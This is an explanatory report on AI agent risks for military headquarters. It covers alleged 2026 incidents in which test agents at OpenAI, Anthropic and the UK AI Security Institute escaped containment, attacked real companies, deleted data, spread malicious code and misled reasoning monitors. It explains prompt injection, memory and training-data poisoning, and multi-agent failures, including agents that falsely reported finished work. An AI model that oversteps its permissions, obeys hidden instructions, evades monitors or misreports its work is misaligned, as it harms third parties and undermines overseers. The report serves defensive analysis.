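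OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect it to the intrusion.

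### Government sites and the California lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by then. Losing control does not necessarily mean a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

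The complaint also mentions Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes alleged access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. The databases may belong to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither account of the complaint names Medicare, but Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government bodies after what GovTech Review calls the "Medicare incident". In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites.

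After OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. In August the company had said that it expected staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Either this alert was rated less severe or the rule failed in its first weeks.

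### Anthropic's three organisations, and a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, each involving an attack on a different organisation. The incidents spanned six runs, four of which attacked the same company. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. According to their prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

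The three cases ended differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
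- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic corrected this account. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other cases as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. Because the reviewer was a model from the same family, an independent check would be valuable. METR has agreed to investigate.

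### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public offers of collaboration, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

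AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert and has found no real-world harm. It also says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

### Which safeguards were off

All three organisations ran these tests without some of the protections in the versions customers use. They wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, which a filter that blocks attacks would hide.

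| Tests | What was off or missing | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity), automatic review of actions, the usual standing instructions, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, then OpenAI had an alert of its own |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and the usual monitoring; internet access was open by mistake | Staff searched old records, in one case about seven months later |
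| AISI | The developers' cyber classifiers; internet access was open on purpose, with no monitoring built for the test | An alert flagged data leaving a test system, up to three days after the behaviour began |

The missing protections would probably have helped a lot. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models in a repeat test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

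Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents, and some that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors treated the claim as true.

### What the incident rates measure

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but the rate varied widely between models. It was nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models combined. None in 44 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents built on what others had left.

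Anthropic's reported rate fell from six runs in 141,006 in July, or one in 23,501, to seven in 481 million in September, or about one in 69 million. Anthropic had by then widened the search to training environments, tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and logs from subagents. Most of these probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system, so the drop doesn't mean the models became 3,000 times safer.

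The probability of an incident is the probability that an agent gets an opening, such as an open connection and a task it can't complete as intended, multiplied by the probability that it then oversteps. When Anthropic recreated such an opening in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. At the 80% rate, seven or eight openings among the 141,006 runs would be enough to produce six bad runs. The low overall rate may therefore reflect how rare openings were more than how the models behave when they get one.

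The Hugging Face figures also depend on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. They were more than half of the agents that used the message board.

California's figure of over 80 can't be converted into a rate because the number of tests is not public. Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may prove trivial, but with a total that large, comparing "four" with "80" would be meaningless unless the companies use the same definition.

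### Bad goals or bad containment

One explanation is that developers trained models to be good at hacking, told them to hack, and failed to contain them. In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was really isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do.

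The other explanation is misalignment, a mismatch between what people want and what the model tends to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. It also believes that unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents had learned to work together legitimately. If so, the company accidentally trained the behaviour.

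Anthropic has given both explanations for its incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards concluding they were in a simulation.

Anthropic reached this view by reading the models' reasoning more closely, analysing their internal activity and running experiments. In the experiments, it restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often once Anthropic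 added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

A clear statement of scope might have prevented most of the harm in Opus 4.7's case. This seems less likely for Mythos 5, which wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and later published it.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached strangers' computers, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But containment doesn't explain why some agents stopped and others carried on. Like the gym assistant, the models pursued their assigned goal with too little regard for the people affected. Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal, so "misaligned goals" isn't quite the right description.

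The parties to this dispute also have a stake in which explanation is accepted. A company can present misalignment as a hard scientific problem that its competitors share. Weak containment sounds more like negligence, which suits a state that is suing. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The answer matters to an armed force, which can build stronger containment itself but has to rely on the developer to retrain the model.

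### From the test range to a headquarters

The tests probably exaggerate the danger from an ordinary staff agent. Nobody tells a folder-tidying agent to break into a computer, and it would normally run with its safeguards on. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside tests.

However, the gym assistant was in ordinary use, and its task, booking a class, had nothing to do with hacking. Military cyber agents also do work much closer to what the tests involved, although Army Cyber Command reports that none of its agents has so far acted outside its assigned task. An agent that hunts intruders needs to know how they operate, and one built to attack opponents' networks can hardly run with a filter that blocks attacks. A force might therefore switch off the same protections for these agents that the laboratories switched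 off, and for longer than a test lasts.

Some conditions may be worse in a headquarters than in a laboratory. People who run a benchmark can find and remove impossible tasks, but a staff officer can't prevent a server from failing or a colleague from being asleep when an agent needs an approval. The agent may also start with valid credentials for systems that a test agent would have to break into. If it uses them to go beyond its task, its actions may look as routine as the procurement agent's, and they may not trigger the kind of alert that AISI received.

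The laboratories' mistakes suggest some simple precautions. None of Anthropic's prompts listed which systems were in scope, and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. A headquarters could put a list of permitted systems and a rule about real people in an agent's standing instructions, and could accept "this can't be done within my limits" as a valid result. AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so removing impossible tasks won't be enough. Written rules won't be enough either, since the agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases already had instructions that should have stopped them.

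## Hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Agents can overstep on their own, but an outsider can also make one overstep by putting instructions in something it will read. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no password, and an email to the right office or a web page the agent is likely to open may be enough.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result as a single sequence of tokens. The surrounding program marks where each document starts and ends, and developers train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat documents only as information. The model usually does so, but nothing guarantees it. A well-written database program sends commands and data separately, so the database won't run a customer's surname as a command even if it looks like one. Language models have no separate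 channel for data, so a sentence in a document can affect the model's next action just as a sentence from the user can.

In its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an email. The email contains hidden instructions to send out all recent internal communications. If the attack works, the model follows these instructions as if they came from the user.

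Attackers can make the text invisible to a person who opens the same email. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Security researchers call hiding hostile instructions in material an agent reads indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the request. Vetting the people who type requests doesn't prevent indirect injection, because a headquarters can't vet everyone who writes something its agents will read.

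### From a forum post to a leak

Suppose an intelligence section has an agent that summarises captured papers and posts from public forums. The agent can search the section's shared drive for background. It can also send mail, because the analysts want their summary at six every morning.

1. An opponent writes a forum post about fuel deliveries and includes a passage addressed to any AI system that reads it.
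2. The agent collects the post along with two hundred others, and the program adds them all to the prompt.
3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and searches the shared drive for a patrol schedule.
4. The model requests a tool call that mails the schedule to an outside address. The mail server accepts it, because the agent's account may send mail.
5. At six the analysts receive an ordinary summary.

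The agent has become a confused deputy, using its own access to serve someone who has never had an account on the network. The leak required text from an outsider, access to private files and a way to send data out.

Taking away the mail tool may not be enough, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. Without sending a message, Copilot would then retrieve other internal data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls this the first prompt injection against a product in use that needed no click from the victim.

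*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such leaks are possible in a widely used office product, but not that attackers were already causing them.

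A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. A defence organisation that uses an agent on a supplier's cloud could also miss such requests unless the supplier shares its logs.

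### Why intelligence work is exposed

An intelligence section collects hostile text on purpose because it wants to understand what an opponent writes, whereas most companies can treat such text as an exception. Richard and colleagues count manipulation by adversaries among the normal conditions of command and control, and point out that agents choose which sources to query. The people who approve an agent therefore can't list everything it will read.

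The opponent can plant text in an online archive, or in files it expects to lose, long before anyone collects the material and without knowing which office will read it. Anthropic warns that one hostile passage on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

A separate classified network with no route to the internet makes data theft much harder, but hostile text still gets in when someone copies forum posts across for analysis. That text can distort the agent's summary even if the agent can't send anything out.

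Small distortions in what an agent reports may be more useful to an opponent than stolen files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public attack competition in which hostile text in a marketing email gets an agent to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An opponent who wants to hide an armoured unit might need the agent to drop just one report out of two hundred. No data leaves the network, so there is no suspicious traffic to detect, and analysts rarely look for a report they don't know exists.

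Armies have long planted false documents, which mislead only readers who believe them. A careful analyst can compare such a document with other reports, but an instruction hidden in a document can change how an AI agent handles those other reports, including the true ones.

### Poisoned memory and poisoned training data

Prompt injection works through text in the current prompt and ends when that text is gone. Memory poisoning lasts longer because the agent saves something from what it reads. After reading a hostile forum post, for example, it might store a note that a certain source is unreliable. A week later, it would still read that note as part of its own records, even if the post had been deleted. Staff would have to find and remove the note.

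Memory also makes any earlier test of the agent less reliable. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that retains information is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker publishes text, hoping that a developer will collect it for training. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list this separately from prompt injection and warn that corrupted training data can degrade or bias an agent's decisions. A filter on incoming documents can't detect the poisoning, because the prompt may contain nothing hostile. A headquarters can switch to another model, but only someone able to retrain the poisoned model can repair it.

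Each of these attacks therefore needs a different response. An officer who finds a strange summary should save the source documents and the agent's memory before restarting anything, or it may be impossible to tell which attack took place.

### What the public competitions found

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, using simulated tools in 44 scenarios. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and all 22 models broke their rules repeatedly.

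Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then replayed a selection of the best attacks, and most agents failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition that was limited to indirect attacks. Where applicable, attackers also had to keep the agent's final answer free of any sign that something had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

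These rates probably overstate the danger from any single hostile document, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real opponent would usually have to guess both. The organisers call their results an upper bound only for attacks within a single turn, and they didn't test whether a hostile note could persist in memory.

However, an opponent can practise its attacks on a model it can buy. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Keeping a headquarters' choice of model secret would therefore provide only limited protection.

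### The developers' own figures

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Gray Swan and its partners built a new test from 28 further scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports that single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic.

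OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a similar improvement. Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, compared with 3.77% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and this test, so Astra may do worse against attackers who work differently.

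How well a model resists hidden instructions also depends on its task. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test. A low rate in one setting is poor evidence of a low rate in another, and none of these tests involved summarising captured documents.

### Why a low rate can still fail

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a model that withstands 99% of attacks would probably fail at least once against an opponent who can try a hundred times. To keep the risk below 5% over a hundred attempts, q would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

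Published results allow a rough check of the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its screen. The other two rows come from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | What the formula predicts |
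|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repetition helped the attacker in every case, but less than the formula predicts, probably because q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between situations. Suppose q is 2% in half of all situations and zero in the rest. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable half, which is about 43% of all situations. With the average q of 1%, the formula predicts 63%.

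Anthropic's coding test fits this explanation. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker got through in 13 of 40 scenarios. The formula predicts about 27. This is partly good news for a headquarters, since testing can reveal weak situations that an average rate would hide, before an opponent finds them.

An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent that analyzes intelligence with as little as a forum post containing hidden instructions. If the agent reads 10,000 documents a day, it could encounter a hundred hostile ones in a morning.

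Repeated attempts give the defenders more chances to notice an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, exposes the attacker with probability d and otherwise has no effect, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being caught with probability q/(q + d). If q is 1%, that probability is 50% when d is 1% and 10% when d is 9%. Improving detection can therefore help as much as improving the model, as long as the defenders can shut the attacker out once they notice, which is hard if the attacker can open a new forum account in a minute.

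### Training and filters

Developers train a model to resist hidden instructions by attacking it many times and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. This training needs no extra work from the headquarters and has produced most of the recent gains in resistance. However, the model may also learn to ignore instructions it should follow, such as those in a checklist file that an officer has told it to work through.

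Trained resistance to hidden instructions also varies from model to model. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the smaller versions. An office that switches to a cheaper version could weaken its defences without noticing. The Pentagon aims to use new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to test their resistance.

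A filter is a second program that inspects text before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls its filters probes. In the coding test, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4. In some products Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario.

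Safeguards have done less well elsewhere. VentureBeat reports that they lowered attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Fixed tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

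A captured military order consists of instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions may flag the documents that analysts most want. If it wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 documents a day, someone has to check those 100 documents. If the filter discards them instead, an opponent could hide a real order by making it look like an attack on the agent.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

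A stronger approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and to build the system so that fooling the model can't change what the system does. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because the same attacks work on so many models.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't call tools, and only fills in values such as a date or a summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any tool call that breaks a rule.

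In the forum case, the first model would write a program that reads the posts, summarises them and mails the summary to the analysts. Only the second model would read the hostile passage. The attack would fail even if that model followed the hostile instructions, because it can't search the shared drive or add a recipient to the list, which the program fixed before anyone opened the posts.

Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which controls where information may flow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. The protection therefore depends on how the rules are written. If a rule lets the agent reply to any address given in a document, whoever wrote the document can still choose where the reply goes.

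These designs reduce an agent's usefulness most when the next step depends on what a document says. An analyst may want an agent to read a captured notebook and follow up its leads, but no program written in advance can list those leads. The designers could let the second model choose from a few permitted steps, such as looking up a name in one database. That restores some of the usefulness but gives the notebook's author a little influence over what the agent does. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and strict ones will block some legitimate work.

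Separation protects secrets better than it protects accuracy, because the second model still writes the summary and hostile text can make it leave out the armoured unit. A headquarters could reduce this risk by having a fresh copy of the model read each document alone, so that hostile text in one can't affect the summary of another. The agent would then miss connections between documents, which analysts often want it to find. They could recover some of these connections by comparing the separate summaries, although a summary can carry hostile text to the next agent that reads it.

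A much simpler version of the same idea would be enough for the six o'clock summary. The agent could write its summary to a file, and an ordinary scheduled program could mail that file to a fixed list of analysts. The agent would then not need the mail tool, and for most posts it would not need the shared drive either. Each morning, an analyst could read a few randomly chosen original posts and check whether the summary had left anything out.

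## Agents that hand work to other agents

The next reader of an agent's summary is often another agent. On a large task, the orchestrator can split up the work, give the parts to subagents and merge their answers. Suppose an officer asks for a plan to support a battalion that will cross a river on Thursday:

1. The orchestrator decides which parts the plan needs.
2. It writes an instruction for each subagent in ordinary language, such as "Work out how to get fuel to the battalion by 06:00."
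3. Each subagent runs its own loop with its own prompt and tools, often at the same time as the others.
4. Each returns a short written answer.
5. The orchestrator combines the answers into a plan for the officer.

A subagent may see its instruction but not the officer's request, and the orchestrator may see only the subagent's answer, without the forty documents behind it. This has advantages, because a short prompt contains less to distract the model, and the supply subagent doesn't need access to intelligence files. But everything one agent needs from another's work has to fit into a few sentences. Ordinary programs usually exchange data in fixed fields, so a program that expects a date can reject a message without one, whereas an agent will accept almost any readable paragraph.

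### What changes at a handover

Suppose an intelligence report states that one unconfirmed source said on 3 March that the north bridge could carry 20-tonne trucks. An agent summarises this as "The north bridge can probably carry 20-tonne trucks." The next agent shortens that to "Trucks can use the north bridge." Each sentence is a passable summary of the one before, but the final version omits the source, the date, the doubt and the weight limit. A driver relying on it could take a 30-tonne fuel truck onto the bridge.

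An agent may also pass on its own guesses as facts. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps a naval force's picture of the sea up to date from one watch to the next. The system hands over its inferences together with the sensor observations, and the officer coming on watch can't tell which is which. They also warn that an error seems more authoritative each time another agent relays it. If three agents repeat the claim about the bridge, it may look as if three sources support it.

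Authority can grow in the same way. The officer asks the orchestrator to "look into" sending fuel ahead, and the orchestrator tells the supply subagent to "arrange" it. The subagent has permission to book trucks, so it books them, even though nobody decided to send the fuel.

An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on hostile text with it. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which one language model passed a hostile prompt to another. A headquarters might take the mail tool away from the agent that reads forum posts, but this helps little if that agent passes its summary to another agent that can send mail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state the general rule that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who takes over B can affect A as well.

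A fixed handover form with fields for the source, the date, the confidence level and the person who gave permission would prevent some of these errors. Software could reject a form with an empty field, but it couldn't check whether the agent had filled in the fields correctly.

### Three valid answers and an unsound plan

Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning system with separate subagents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each subagent returns a valid answer, but the answers may assume different timings and positions for the same forces. The river crossing, whose details are invented, shows how this could happen.

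| Subagent | Its answer | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fuel trucks cross the north bridge at 05:30 and reach the battalion by 06:00 | The bridge is standing |
| Strike | Aircraft destroy the north bridge at 04:00 to delay enemy reinforcements | A drone has confirmed that there are no civilians on the bridge |
| Collection | The only drone watches the south road from 03:00 to 07:00, because least is known about it | Nobody needs the drone elsewhere |

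At 04:00 the drone is over the south road, so nobody can check the bridge for civilians. If the aircraft destroy the bridge anyway, the fuel trucks that arrive an hour and a half later won't be able to cross, and the battalion on the far bank may run out of fuel.

Testing the subagents one at a time would not reveal the fault. The supply subagent could plan a hundred routes correctly on maps where the bridge exists, and the strike subagent could pick a hundred sensible targets. Testing the orchestrator alone may not help either. It could notice the clash if the supply subagent mentions the bridge, but if the subagent reports only that fuel will arrive by 06:00, the orchestrator has nothing to compare with the strike.

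Comparing the answers in pairs would catch the clash over the bridge but would miss others. If there are 100,000 litres of fuel and three subagents each plan to use 40,000, there is enough for any two of the plans, but all three together need 120,000. Three answers can be combined in four ways (three pairs and one group of three), and ten answers can be combined in 1,013. A headquarters can't test every combination, but an ordinary program that adds up fuel, aircraft and time slots could find many of these conflicts in the finished plan.

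Security has the same problem. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3% of attacks when used alone. An attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43% of the time.

It is also hard to say who is to blame for the bad plan. Rerouting the fuel would have solved one problem, and rescheduling the drones would have solved the other. Choosing a different target would have solved both, but the strike subagent had answered its question well. The orchestrator merged the subagents' answers badly, perhaps because a developer had told the subagents to keep their answers short. The officer approved the plan, perhaps after reading three sections that each made sense.

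Human staffs produce plans like this too, but the supply and strike planners would normally talk to each other, and one of them would probably mention the bridge. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when an orchestrator takes over the coordination.

### The OpenClaw study

The best-known study of agents that deal with each other and with strangers is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Harvard, MIT and other institutions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer, and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run almost any command and edit their own standing instructions. Twenty researchers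 spent two weeks trying to make them fail and found at least ten significant security breaches.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One gave such a person a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but sent the whole email that contained it when asked for that email. In a third case, an agent wiped its own email setup to protect somebody's secret and announced that the secret was gone, although its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. Agents in other tests made similar false reports of finished work.

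Several cases involved agents influencing one another:

- An outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could still edit. Ash then sent the link to another agent, although nobody had asked it to.
- Two agents that had been told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. One also set up a permanent background job to check for new messages.
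- An impostor claimed that two agents' owner had lost control of his accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking one of the accounts that the impostor said was stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation.
- An agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was making suspicious requests. Mira had been complying and became more careful.

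The last case is encouraging, and the agents also resisted some attacks, including an attempt to make one of them broadcast hostile instructions to others. However, Doug's warning and Ash's planted rules spread in much the same way, and an agent that receives such advice may be unable to tell a real warning from a planted rule.

Shapira and colleagues looked for what can go wrong but did not measure how often it does. They also gave the agents far broader permissions than a careful headquarters would. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) has since counted similar failures on fixed tasks. OpenClaw completed 42% of errands and kept the user's trust in 74% of runs that contained a trap. Fo, an agent running on the researchers' own instructions, completed 71% of errands and kept the user's trust in 94% of runs with a trap. OpenClaw lacked some of the tools the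 errands needed, so its low completion rate is only partly due to poor judgement.

Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* reports the OpenClaw study alongside claims by Edgerunner AI, which makes a military agent called WarClaw. Its founder, Tyler Xuan Saltsman, argues that agents from the big AI companies pose a particular risk to armed forces. The study only weakly supports buying WarClaw instead, because it didn't test WarClaw or any other military model. Many of the failures came from broad permissions and poor identity checks, which can undermine an agent built on any model.

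### A failure that spreads

In the hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small coordination fault slows the system down and leads some agents to invent results. Handovers between agents spread the problem. The overload grows because the agents keep passing each other vaguely worded tasks. One agent picks up a bad tool, which then sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. Because the other agents trust the second one, it can spread false information and reach sensitive data.

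In a headquarters, staff would probably notice the slowdown first. If they fixed it by restarting the system, they might consider the incident closed, even though the invented results were still in the plan and the data was already gone.

The guide does not estimate how likely such a cascade is. Parts of one have happened separately. The OpenClaw agents got into a loop that lasted nine days, but it used only about 60,000 tokens, too few to strain any computer. Agents at Hugging Face passed work and bad judgements to one another. A full cascade would need several safeguards to fail in a row, or one shared weakness, such as agents that accept whatever another agent tells them.

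### When several agents do better than one

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models how errors add up in a team. Suppose each of n subagents independently makes an error with probability p, and any error that reaches the final answer causes the team to fail. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For three subagents with a 5% error rate, that is about 14%. If the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n. Catching three quarters of the errors would lower the three-subagent team's failure rate to just under 4%.

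The paper defines "error amplification" as the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and shows that it can't exceed n for a team of n independent subagents. It also quotes earlier measurements of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. Under the model, a value of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. If the teams were smaller, either their errors must have been linked in some way that the model leaves out, or the earlier researchers defined the ratio differently.

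In the model, the ratio also makes teams look worse than they are, because it compares the risk of failing at the whole job with the risk of failing at one part. A single agent that did all three parts, with a 5% risk of error in each, would also fail 14% of the time.

A fairer comparison includes both what a team gains from specialisation and what it loses in handovers. Let q be the probability that a single agent gets a part right, r the probability that a specialised subagent does, and h the probability that the subagent's answer is passed on intact. The team does better on each part if r × h > q. If q is 90% and r is 97%, h has to be above about 93%. Even then, correct parts may not make a sound plan, as in the bridge example.

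The experimental evidence for teams of agents is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures on six benchmarks. After the researchers accounted for other factors, measured error amplification had no detectable effect on performance (p = 0.658), which is a reason not to read too much into a figure like 17.2. Their full formula explained only about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to, so it would be a poor guide to whether a particular headquarters should use a team.

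In the same study, hybrid teams, which mix central control with direct messages between agents, needed 44.3 exchanges per task, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. All the systems had about 4,800 tokens of text to work with, so a hybrid team's average exchange was only about a sixth as long as a single agent's. Richard and colleagues also cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

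*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a more hopeful result. The coordination at Hugging Face led the researchers to try having many agents work on useful problems, and they report that this succeeded where their earlier tools had not.

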